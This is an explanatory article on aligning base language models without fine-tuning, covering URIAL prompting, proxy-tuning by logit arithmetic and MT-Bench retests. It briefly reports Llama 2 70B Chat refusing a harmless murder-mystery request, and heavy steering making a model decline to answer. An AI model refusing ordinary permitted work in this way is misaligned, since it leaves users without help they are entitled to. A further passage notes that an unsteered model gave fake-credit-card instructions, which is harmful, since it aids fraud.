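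Hua and colleagues then built new prompts from three restyled examples. Their best all-round set scored slightly higher than URIAL with Mistral 7B (4.60 against 4.50), almost the same with Llama 2 7B and slightly lower with OLMo 7B. Choosing the original examples at random before restyling them lowered value impact by only about 0.1 points.

Singla and colleagues automated prompt writing. In their method, DRPO, GPT-4 chooses criteria that suit each question, scores an answer on them and suggests improvements. A search program keeps the most promising revisions and repeats the process, first for the example answers and then for the system message. When a user asks a question, DRPO retrieves the two finished examples most similar to it.

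This raised Mistral 7B from URIAL's 3.56 to 4.06, above the tuned model's 3.66. But the tuned model also reached 4.06 with a prompt made in the same way. With such prompts, the Llama 2 70B base model reached 4.23 and the chat model 4.36. A fair test of tuning should therefore give both models a good prompt. On that test, tuning added nothing for Mistral and 0.13 points for Llama 2 70B. The judge was from the same GPT-4 family as the model that wrote the prompts.

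### What Lin and colleagues concluded

Lin and colleagues concluded that when the base model is well pretrained, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF may be less crucial than people had believed. They limited this conclusion to the situations they evaluated, and advised against replacing tuning with URIAL in all cases. Their doubts about coding and mathematics fit their results by category, in which the open models, including those with URIAL, lagged behind OpenAI's models on coding, mathematics and scientific topics.

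They also gave two examples of their own in which tuning made the answer worse. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the tuned Mistral answered no, while the base model with URIAL correctly named Meta Platforms. When a user wanted a creative twist for a murder mystery, Llama 2 70B Chat refused to promote murder mysteries and proposed a scavenger hunt instead, while the base model with URIAL offered ten ideas.

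The mystery example also shows a weakness in the scoring. The last five ideas are the same sentence with one detail changed: the killer turns out to be someone previously thought to be a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. Yet GPT-4 gave the answer full marks on all five aspects and praised its variety.

Adding the earlier turns to the prompt as further examples can extend the method to longer conversations. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this in a four-turn chat about a cocktail, but they didn't score later turns systematically. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) reports that tuned models beat URIAL on MT-Bench in most cases.

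A fixed prompt is useful for research even if it falls short of tuning. It lets researchers check a model during pretraining, and it makes comparisons between base models fairer, because companies tune their models with different data and methods.

### Other uses of example answers

Researchers have since used examples for more than making a model behave like a general assistant. *A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (2025) describes a proposal to choose examples that best reflect a particular culture, so that the model adopts that culture's values.

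Other projects try to reproduce one person's writing style. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, worked with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are already tuned, so their method adds personal style to an existing assistant. It needs fewer than ten texts per person and builds the prompt in a loop:

1. The model sees some of the person's texts and writes its own version of another one.
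2. It compares its version with the real text and explains the differences in style.
3. If the version falls short, the program adds it to the prompt as a bad example, together with the explanation.
4. The process repeats with other texts, and the researchers keep the prompt that works best on texts they had set aside.

A GPT-4o judge then decided whether the model's text or the person's real text was closer in style to other samples by that person. On students' emails and essays, Claude's texts won 54.5 percent of these comparisons, up from 43.5 percent with ordinary examples, and GPT-4o's won 31 percent, up from 21 percent. Leaving out the explanations removed most of the improvement.

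These numbers probably overstate how well the method works, because Cho and colleagues tested it only on the writers whose style the judge recognised most reliably. Smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and the tuned Mistral 7B, did poorly and kept writing in the style of the bad examples.

A few examples are often not enough for a model to pick up an author's style, according to *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026). Scientific writing is especially hard to imitate because its conventions leave little room for individual style, and a model may copy an author's topics instead.

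*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) tests whether a written description of the user's style helps. The model fills in a profile of the user's habits under 28 headings, drafts a text from the user's samples and revises it twice using the profile. This method scored higher than the usual retrieval of past texts in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2 percent on average, on measures of word overlap with what the user wrote. When the model had the profile but no samples, its texts scored worse in all 27.

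## Adding a small model's tuning to a large model's logits

The second route, which borrows the effect of tuning from a smaller model, comes down to one formula for each candidate token:

combined logit = large base + (small tuned − small base)

This kind of formula was introduced in 2021 for a narrower purpose. Two later papers, from October 2023 and January 2024, used it as a substitute for tuning. The best-known claim about the method, from the second paper, is that it closes 88 percent of the gap between a 70-billion-parameter base model and its chat version.

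### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to keep GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They tuned one copy of the model, the "expert", on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They tuned another, the "anti-expert", on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked. An untouched GPT-2 then wrote text with these logits:

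combined logit = base + α × (expert − anti-expert)

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and the researchers chose 2. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (expert's probability ÷ anti-expert's probability)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of comments have in common, such as informal spelling, and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity.

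GPT-2 continued 10,000 harmless openings 25 times each. For 52 percent of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic, and steering cut this to 12.8 percent. When the expert wrote the continuations alone, the figure was 46.4 percent, so most of the improvement came from the contrast with the anti-expert. Tuned copies of the smallest GPT-2 steered the larger one just as well, cutting the figure to 11.8 percent, though the text became less fluent. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 that ran on OpenAI's servers.

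Imitating tuning only requires a different choice of models, with a small chat model as the expert and its base version as the anti-expert. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) called this emulated fine-tuning in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) called it proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Both groups left α at 1 in their main experiments.

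### A worked example

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and the next token can only be "Paris", "Lyon" or a token that starts a new question. With invented logits, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate token | Large base | Small tuned | Small base | Difference between small models | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 3.5 |
| Lyon | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
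| Start of a new question | 3.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

On its own, the large base model assigns a probability of 59 percent to a new question, 36 percent to "Paris" and 5 percent to "Lyon". The small models give both cities the same logit, so they don't help choose between the cities. But tuning has made the small model much less likely to reply with another question. After the program adds the difference, the probabilities are 84 percent for "Paris", 11 percent for "Lyon" and 4 percent for a new question.

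The odds of "Paris" against "Lyon" stay at 7.4 to 1 because both cities gained half a point. The combined model therefore gets the fact from the large model and the tendency to answer from the small pair. This works only if tuning the small model hasn't distorted the facts. If tuning had raised "Lyon" by over 2 points more than "Paris", the combined model would have ranked "Lyon" above "Paris".

### Why the difference can stand in for tuning

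Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula by treating tuning as reinforcement learning. Their derivation has four steps, in which x is a prompt, y is a complete answer and π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives that answer:

1. Tuning looks for a model that earns a high reward r(x, y) without moving far from the base model. It maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β × KL(π ‖ π_base), where β sets the penalty for moving away.
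2. This problem has a known solution: π_tuned(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Each answer's probability goes up or down according to its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y)/β = log(π_tuned(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + log Z(x). Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, the log ratio alone shows how much better one answer scores than another. Mitchell and colleagues call it the implicit reward.
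4. A larger base model now takes the place of the original one, while the implicit reward stays the same: π(y|x) is proportional to π_large base(y|x) × π_small tuned(y|x) / π_small base(y|x).

The link between models and rewards in the third step comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which used it to train models on human preferences without reinforcement learning. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so taking logarithms turns the last formula into a sum over tokens. At each token, this sum has the same three terms as the logit formula. Each model's logits and log-probabilities differ there only by a constant, which doesn't change the softmax output.

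The first three steps hold even if the small model's developers didn't use reinforcement learning, because the reward can be defined as the log ratio between any tuned model and its base model. Since the steps hold for any such pair, we can learn little from them about how tuning works. Only the last step could fail, because it assumes that a reward recovered from two small models suits a large one.

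In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee for such swaps. If the KL divergence between the old and new base models is at most ε, and the rewards aren't too extreme, the divergence between the two steered models is at most of the order of √ε. This is reassuring for a developer who replaces a base model with a slightly newer one, but the bound is weak when the new model is very different, as one ten times larger may be.

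*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the same formula to approximate a large model trained on different data. According to the paper, no choice of α can recover the target model exactly unless the difference between the two large models is linear in the logits.

### What happens when the program normalises token by token

After the swap, Z(x) is a sum over every answer the large model could write, and there are far too many answers to compute it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore rescale the probabilities separately at each token, and proxy-tuning does the same when it applies softmax to the combined logits.

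This changes nothing with the original base model, because multiplying its probabilities by the ratio gives the small tuned model's probabilities, which already add up to 1 at every position. With a different base model, the total before rescaling varies, and in the France example it is 0.96. The exact solution would account for the totals at later positions when choosing the current token.

Suppose the token-by-token version picks tokens A and B half the time each, and the answer ends one token later. If the total at the last position is 1.2 after A and 0.6 after B, the exact solution picks A two-thirds of the time.

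There is also a question of what the small models' difference measures at a single token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that for an optimally tuned model it has three parts:

β × log(π_tuned / π_base) = reward for the token + value after the token − value before it

"Value" here is roughly the total reward still to come if the tuned model continues from that point. A token can therefore score well because the small model is good at continuing from it. For instance, tuning might teach a small model to avoid long calculations it usually gets wrong. A large model could finish such a calculation correctly, but the borrowed difference would still make it less likely to try.

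Another objection, from *CPT* (2024), is that the small model is tuned alone but used in combination with two others, so its training can only find a sub-optimal solution for the combination. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) includes the larger model's logits in the small model's training, but warns that with too much weight on them, the small model may rely on the larger one and pick up its noise. With either paper's method, a developer has to train a small model specially and can't just download a chat model.

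### Facts from pretraining, helpfulness from tuning

Mitchell and colleagues mainly used the method to find out what each stage of training contributes. They worked with three model families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon, and compared four models in each:

- a small tuned model
- a large tuned model
- a large base model with the small models' tuning difference ("up-scaling")
- a small base model with the large models' tuning difference ("down-scaling").

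The models answered 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied with each answer, and checked the answers for factual errors. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the small tuned model gets 0 and the large tuned model gets 1.

Up-scaling achieved nearly 70 percent of the improvement in factual accuracy, with a smaller gain in helpfulness. Down-scaling mostly improved helpfulness. Pretraining a larger model therefore seems mainly to add knowledge, while tuning a larger model seems mainly to make its answers more satisfying.

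The accuracy result is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. The helpfulness result is less favorable to proxy-tuning, because it suggests that directly tuning a large model teaches it something that is missing from the difference between the small models' logits.

Both findings rely on GPT-4's judgments. Crowd workers agreed with it only 61 percent of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully examined 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77 percent of them.

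The same arithmetic can blend two kinds of tuning. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one small model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness, then combined the resulting changes in logits in varying proportions. This produced a smooth range of compromises between the two goals without retraining, and a larger base model improved the whole range.

### Proxy-tuning Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used existing benchmarks to test how close the method comes to real tuning. They steered the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 with the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models. They gave none of the models worked examples in the prompt, because the chat models had trouble following their format.

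Besides AlpacaFarm and GSM8K, the tests included ToxiGen and TruthfulQA. ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group of people and measures how often it responds with toxic text, so lower scores are better. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its open-ended form, two trained classifiers check whether an answer is both true and informative.

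These are the results for the largest model, in percent:

| Benchmark | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K (correct) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (toxic) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (correct) | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended (true and informative) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

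The last column averages 87 percent, slightly below the published 88.1, but the individual results vary widely. Proxy-tuning nearly matched the chat model when GPT-4 judged the answers, but it closed only about half of the gap in mathematics. The 121 percent for open-ended TruthfulQA raises the average.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, 92.3 percent of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8 percent of the chat model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, while proxy-tuning leaves that knowledge intact. However, part of the difference between the proxy-tuned model and the base model may come from prompting. On both forms of TruthfulQA, every chat model, including the small one used for steering, received a system prompt telling it not to share false information. The base models didn't, so the difference between the small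 models' logits reflects the prompt as well as the tuning.

Steering replaced the base model's first-choice token at 17.3 percent of positions on AlpacaFarm, most often near the start of an answer, and at 13.5 percent on GSM8K. In GSM8K equations, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 on the right-hand side, where it gives the result. The borrowed tuning thus influenced the model's reasoning more than its arithmetic.

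### How the starting point changes the result

The 88 percent figure measures progress from the large base model. But anyone who uses proxy-tuning already has the small chat model, which could answer the questions alone at much lower cost. Measured from there, the gains look smaller:

| Benchmark | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 70% |
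| GSM8K | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 31% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 27% |

On these three benchmarks, the average falls from 72 percent to 42 percent. The calculation doesn't work for the other two because the small chat model already produced no toxic text on ToxiGen and scored 81.3 percent on open-ended TruthfulQA, higher than the large chat model.

The contrast is even greater for the 13-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaFarm, proxy-tuning closed 95 percent of the gap between the base model and the directly tuned model, but only 19 percent of the gap between the small chat model and the directly tuned model. The proxy-tuned model's win rate was less than one percentage point higher than the small chat model's.

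Both calculations are correct. Starting from the large base model shows how much of the effect of tuning one can get without tuning that model. For deciding whether to run the large model, it is more useful to start from the small chat model and see how much the large one adds. Mitchell and colleagues measured from the small tuned model, so their 70 percent for factual accuracy isn't comparable with the 88 percent.

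The base model's score of 9.6 percent on GSM8K understates how well Llama 2 70B can do school mathematics. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 56.8 percent for the same base model with eight worked examples in its prompt. That is higher than the proxy-tuned model's 32.0 percent and even the chat model's 51.8 percent, although neither of those models was given examples.

One test problem asks how much Janet earns from selling the eggs left after breakfast and baking. Without examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter base model answered only "$16". The proxy-tuned version worked through the problem in steps and got the correct answer, $18. Eight solved problems in the prompt would also show the base model that it should write out its steps.

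The two sets of scores come from different testing programs, so small differences between them mean little. But a rise from 9.6 to 56.8 is large enough to show that most of the zero-shot gap in mathematics didn't come from missing ability. On this task, a prompt with examples would have helped the large base model more than proxy-tuning did.

That isn't true at every size. With eight examples, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 14.6 percent, below the 23.0 percent its chat version scored without examples. The 13-billion-parameter base model scored 28.7 percent, slightly more than its proxy-tuned version (26.4) but less than its chat version (32.4).

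### Code and single tasks

A small model tuned for a special purpose can also do the steering. Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model, which Meta had trained further on program code and then on Python. The score is an estimate of how often at least one of ten attempted solutions passes the tests:

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, trained on code | 68.9 | 53.6 |
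| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B, trained on code | 89.2 | 67.6 |

Proxy-tuning closed only about 30 percent of the gap from the base model. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, the combination of three models did worse than the small code model alone. At 13 billion parameters, the combination did worse on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suspect that a larger base model's general knowledge adds little once a small model has specialised in code.

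The results were better when the team tuned small models on a single task. On GSM8K, adding the small model's tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter base model's score from 9.6 to 53.9 percent, compared with 40.6 for the small tuned model alone and 67.9 for tuning the large model directly. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it raised the score from 45.2 to 62.7 percent, compared with 55.8 for the small tuned model and almost the same as the 63.1 from direct tuning.

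These gains include a good deal of formatting. The training solutions for GSM8K end with four hash symbols and the final answer, and so did at least 99.7 percent of the proxy-tuned models' solutions. The large base model had never trained on those solutions, so a small model can pass on even an unusual format. The DExperts method might have prevented this, because it first discarded every token to which the base model assigned a low probability.

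TriviaQA answers counted as correct only if they exactly matched the reference answer or a listed alternative. The base model scored 45.2 percent, which probably understates what it knew. Touvron and colleagues report 82.4 percent for the same model, without examples in the prompt, on a Wikipedia-based part of TriviaQA, though the questions and scoring differ.

Researchers still compare newer methods with proxy-tuning. *CoSteer* (2025), for instance, does so in tests of personalised writing with Qwen and Llama models.

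### How strongly to steer

With α back in the formula, the user can adjust the small models' influence. In the France example, an α of 0.5 would give "Paris" 70 percent and a new question 20 percent. An α of 2 would raise "Paris" to 88 percent and almost rule out a new question.

Liu and colleagues varied α between 0.2 and 2 on TruthfulQA. Answers became more truthful as α increased, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. They suggest that a little steering helps the model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer.

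The steering strength λ has a theoretical interpretation when the base and tuned models are the same size. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that steering with strength λ corresponds to retraining with a KL penalty of β/λ instead of β, so doubling the strength is like halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The correspondence is exact for complete answers and approximate when steering is applied token by token. In their experiments, models steered this way behaved very similarly to retrained models.

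One example is a request for instructions on making a fake credit card. At λ = 0, the model gave instructions. At 1/6, it disapproved of crime but still offered a general overview. At 1, the strength of ordinary tuning, it advised against making one. At 10, it forbade making one, but its text was becoming incoherent, with words running together.

### Running three models

When Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another, proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as the chat model at 13 billion parameters and 1.5 times as long at 70 billion, where a 512-token answer took 88 seconds instead of 56. In a trial with three graphics processors working in parallel, proxy-tuning ran at a similar speed to a tuned model. Adding two 7-billion-parameter models to a 70-billion-parameter model also increases the number of weights held in memory by a fifth.

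Mitchell and colleagues sped up generation by having the small tuned model write several tokens ahead, after which the two base models check the whole block at once. The program keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement and continues from there. With blocks of eight tokens, the speed rose from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15, and the output stayed the same. The method saves time because the small tuned model and the combination agree on most tokens.

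Liu and colleagues also considered steering only some positions, the idea behind nudging. Steering only the first few tokens had limited success because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

Chijiwa and colleagues use two models instead of three. They train a single reward model to produce the adjustment for each token directly, rather than subtracting one small model's outputs from another's. Their method matched emulated fine-tuning in accuracy while using less time and memory, but a developer has to train the reward model, and it only works with base models that have the same vocabulary.

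### Access to the logits

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read all of its logits, but the owner of a closed model decides how much to reveal. In 2021, OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 showed the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. When Liu and colleagues worked with a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the interface showed only five and couldn't continue a partly written answer, so they could steer only one-token answers.

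They therefore used multiple-choice questions, where only the letters A to D matter. The 3,531 questions came from news sites between June 2022 and December 2023, after GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. To create an expert, they searched for ten articles about each question and trained Llama 2 7B on them. This raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4 to 37.2 percent. Adding the difference between the small model's scores before and after training to GPT-3.5's scores raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent.

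Two small models, both much weaker than GPT-3.5, could thus improve it. The 2.3-point gain was statistically significant, but the conditions were favourable because the small model had trained on articles chosen for the test questions. GPT-3.5 was also already a chat model. The experiment therefore tested whether proxy-tuning can pass on recent knowledge, and it provides little evidence about turning a closed base model into an assistant.

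### Models with different vocabularies

Adding and subtracting logits works only if every model has the same vocabulary, because each token's score in one model must be matched to its score in the others. A large base model can therefore be combined only with small models from its own family or others that share its vocabulary.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, removed this restriction. Computers store text as bytes, which have only 256 possible values, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. The researchers convert each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte:

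1. The program finds all the valid token sequences that match the text so far. The last token may extend beyond the end of the text.
2. It groups these sequences by the byte that would come next.
3. It adds up the probabilities in each group.

If the text ends in "hypot", for example, every token sequence that continues it with "h" counts towards the probability of "h", however the model divides the word into tokens. All three models then have scores for the same 256 options, and the proxy-tuning formula works as before. The conversion works with the type of tokenizer that most current open models use. It slows generation because the program chooses one byte at a time, while an English token averages four or five characters.

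Hayase and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with a different tokenizer:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Llama 3.1 8B proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The mathematics result is better evidence for proxy-tuning than anything in the Llama 2 experiments. With five worked examples in the prompt to show the answer format, the base model scored 55.3 percent. Adding the small model's tuning raised that score by 21 points, to 25 points above the small tuned model's. The examples had already supplied the format, so learning it can't explain much of the gain.

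On AlpacaEval 2, by contrast, using a base model eight times as large did not raise the small tuned model's score. This fits Mitchell and colleagues' finding that perceived helpfulness depends mainly on the scale of tuning. On MMLU, the base model had no examples in its prompt and scored little better than guessing, so some of its improvement probably came from learning to give a usable answer.

The experiment didn't include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but the two tuned versions that Lambert and colleagues compared scored around 70 percent on MMLU. The proxy-tuned model scored 59.5 percent, which suggests that direct tuning is still better by around ten points, though the two evaluations may have used different prompts.

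## The prompt method retested on MT-Bench

Most of the evidence for URIAL, the three-example prompt, came from just-eval-instruct, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues had built themselves, and its scores didn't cover follow-up questions. In May 2024, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, by Hao Zhao, Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and Nicolas Flammarion of the Swiss university EPFL, compared prompted and tuned models on all of MT-Bench, including the second turns. They concluded that in-context learning was mostly not sufficient, and revised the paper in 2025 with further experiments.

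### Scores on both turns

In this table, "tuned" means the developer's own chat or instruct version, and scores run from 1 to 10:

| Model | Turn 1, URIAL | Turn 1, tuned | Turn 2, URIAL | Turn 2, tuned | Average, URIAL | Average, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
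| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 7.71 | 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Most of the URIAL scores come from AI2, whose researchers ran the benchmark on their own method, so a setup biased against it can't explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues added scores for Mixtral and the base version of GPT-4, which they accessed through an OpenAI research programme.

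Prompting came close to tuning for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, and led on the first turn. These were the two models with which URIAL had beaten tuning in 2023. The third model from the original study, Llama 2 7B, had been only 0.14 points behind its chat version on just-eval-instruct's five-point scale, but was 1.70 points behind on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. For the models that Lin and colleagues hadn't tested, the average gap on MT-Bench ranged from 0.81 to 2.49 points.

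In all eight pairs, the gap was wider on the second turn. It widened most for GPT-4, from 1.00 on the first turn to 3.99 on the second. The eleven prompted base models on AI2's list, which include Yi, Gemma and Phi-2, also did worse on the second turn. Each lost between 1.0 and 2.4 points, while GPT-3.5 lost 0.3.

The prompted scores changed little under a different judge. When Hua and colleagues ran URIAL on MT-Bench with GPT-4o as the judge, the average scores (with AI2's earlier figures in parentheses) were 4.70 (4.83) for Llama 2 7B, 6.46 (6.67) for Mistral 7B v0.1 and 3.53 (3.41) for OLMo 7B.

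### Why newer models fell further behind

The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama improved by 1.54 points between the second generation and the third. The prompted version got 0.71 points worse. The scores by subject, averaged over both turns, help to explain this:

| Category | Llama 2 70B, URIAL | Llama 2 70B, tuned | Llama 3 70B, URIAL | Llama 3 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4.15 | 3.75 | 4.35 | 7.85 |
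| Maths | 3.60 | 4.10 | 3.80 | 7.35 |
| Reasoning | 6.10 | 5.95 | 4.95 | 6.25 |
| Extraction | 7.70 | 7.40 | 6.20 | 9.75 |
| Humanities | 9.75 | 9.85 | 8.00 | 10.00 |
| Roleplay | 7.33 | 7.90 | 7.25 | 9.30 |
| Science and technology | 8.75 | 9.13 | 8.55 | 9.60 |
| Writing | 9.50 | 9.50 | 8.10 | 9.80 |

In coding and maths, the tuned model's scores roughly doubled while the prompted model's hardly changed. The table doesn't show whether Meta's newer post-training taught these skills or only brought out what the base model had already learned, but URIAL's three examples didn't bring them out. In the version of the prompt that Zhao and colleagues reproduce, the examples are about renewable energy, a maths word problem and deep-frying a turkey, and none of them is a refusal.

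Some of the gap in the humanities scores must come from how well the prompt suits a particular model. With the prompt, Llama 3 70B scored 8.00 and Llama 2 70B scored 9.75, though the newer model is unlikely to know less about the humanities. The base version of GPT-4 scored 5.93, lower than Llama 2 7B (8.08), although it did better in maths and reasoning than any other prompted model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the best examples differ between models because of differences in pretraining. URIAL's examples were chosen without using the newer models.

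With only ten questions in each category, differences of a few tenths mean little.

### The contribution of the decoding settings

URIAL's published results depend on greedy decoding and a repetition penalty as well as the prompt. The penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, which helps keep a base model from repeating itself endlessly. The usual version divides a positive logit by the penalty value. Zhao and colleagues used a value of 1.15 for base models, which turns a logit of 3.0 into 2.6 and cuts that token's odds against the others by about a third.

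With these settings and no prompt, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. The team also varied the temperature and top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, and found that answer quality depended heavily on both. With suitable settings, the base model could already follow instructions fairly well.

The first version of the paper reported a score of 2.93, rather than 6.61, for the same base model without examples. The decoding settings probably account for most of the difference. URIAL closes 79 percent of the gap to the tuned model's 8.06 when measured from 2.93, but 27 percent when measured from 6.61. Changing the prompt and the decoding together can therefore make the prompt seem responsible for an improvement that a small change to the software would have produced.

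On AlpacaEval 2.0, however, the examples clearly helped. This benchmark compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects the win rate for the judge's preference for long answers. Without examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Llama 3.1 8B both had win rates of about 3 percent. A single good example raised this to 12.0 percent for Mistral and 8.7 percent for Llama. Decoding settings can stop a base model from rambling, but they aren't enough for it to compete with GPT-4 Turbo.

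### Which parts of an example matter

Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of the prompt separately. The written rules, which call for well-structured and comprehensive answers, hardly affected the score. Huang and colleagues had found a stronger effect with Llama 2, where the system message helped noticeably when there were no examples.

They then changed the pairing of questions and answers in the examples. These are first-turn scores for Mistral 7B v0.2 from the first version of the paper. The six-example prompt adds three examples that the team had selected by a search:

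| Examples in the prompt | 3 examples | 6 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 7.68 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 5.35 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 5.97 |
| Each question with the next question's answer | 5.04 | 1.80 |
| Questions with answers from other categories | 4.13 | 1.74 |

The model still does fairly well when the examples in its prompt pair a coding question with the answer to another coding question, which has the wrong content but the right form. With six examples whose answers came from a different category, and so had the wrong form as well, the score dropped to 1.74 on a scale that starts at 1.

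This differs from classification. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues showed that a model sorting texts into categories does almost as well when the example labels are random. The examples in such a task mainly show which labels exist, but in a conversation the base model seems to pick up from them how answers relate to questions. Six mismatched pairs are stronger evidence than three that the next answer should be irrelevant too, which would explain why they do more damage.

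Questions without answers are harmful, since their score of 5.90 is below the 6.61 that the base model reaches with good decoding settings. They looked useful at first because they were compared with a score of 2.93. Answers without questions improved the base model's score. A few good answers show the model what to write even when it can't see the questions.

Adding URIAL to the tuned Mistral 7B v0.2 lowered its score from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second. When the prompt contained only the example questions, the first-turn score fell to 4.29, because the model sometimes answered all of them along with the user's. Not every prompt hurts a tuned model, since Singla and colleagues had raised a tuned Mistral's scores with a prompt designed for it.

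### Adding a second turn to the examples

URIAL's examples all end after one answer, which could explain the poor second-turn scores. To test this, Zhao and colleagues had a language model add a follow-up question and answer to the examples. The two-turn versions improved the scores on both turns.

Adding three two-turn examples from another dataset to the URIAL prompt raised the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.43. Labels that separated the single-turn examples from the two-turn ones raised it again, to 6.71. The labels also raised the score of Mistral 7B v0.2 from 5.88 to 6.31, though they sometimes lowered the first-turn score. Using six two-turn examples instead of three didn't help.

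The repair raised Mistral's score from 5.55 with plain URIAL to 6.31, closing a little under half of the gap to the tuned model (7.21). By comparison, Zhou and colleagues had nearly eliminated LIMA's failures in conversation by adding 30 dialogues to its training data. In preference training, *AIR* (2025) reports that multi-turn data slightly improves results on the second turn of MT-Bench but not on single-turn benchmarks.

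### More examples

Newer base models accept much longer prompts. Mistral 7B v0.2 has room for around 50 long examples and Llama 3.1 8B for more than 200. In tasks such as translation and classification, hundreds of examples can make a large difference, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether the same is true when a model acts as an assistant.

They took their examples from the dataset in *Instruct-SkillMix* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024). To create it, GPT-4 Turbo first listed topics that users ask about and the skills each topic requires. A program then drew two skills at random, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a question that needed both, along with a good answer. Combining "developing training programs" with "digital proficiency", for example, produced a request for help planning a computer course for elderly people. The set of 4,000 examples cost less than $600 to create.

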